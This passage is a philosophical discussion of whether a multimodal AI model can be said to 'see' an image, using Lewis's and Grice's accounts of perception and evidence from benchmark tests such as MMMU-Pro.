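The claim "the model sees what is in the picture" can pass on Lewis's account for a particular kind of question if the model's answers change correctly when the picture changes. The filtered MMMU-Pro questions are good evidence of this for GPT-5.1, though swapping the images would be better evidence. The claim has little support for the same model on the microscope test, and it fails when the question is how many stripes an altered logo has. Lewis's requirement applies to each occasion, and a model that uses the image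 in one answer may ignore it in the next.

On Grice's account, a specialist would also have to say whether the route through the encoder and the image tokens is enough like human vision. If "sees" implies having a visual experience, these tests can't establish that a model sees, because they measure only what it does with an image.

Claims can also differ in what they say the model sees. A model connected to a live camera is like the user of Lewis's prosthetic eye, and may see the bridge in front of it. A model given an old photograph is responding to a picture of the bridge as it once was. If the picture came from an image generator, there is no bridge for the model to see, though it may describe every cable in the picture correctly.
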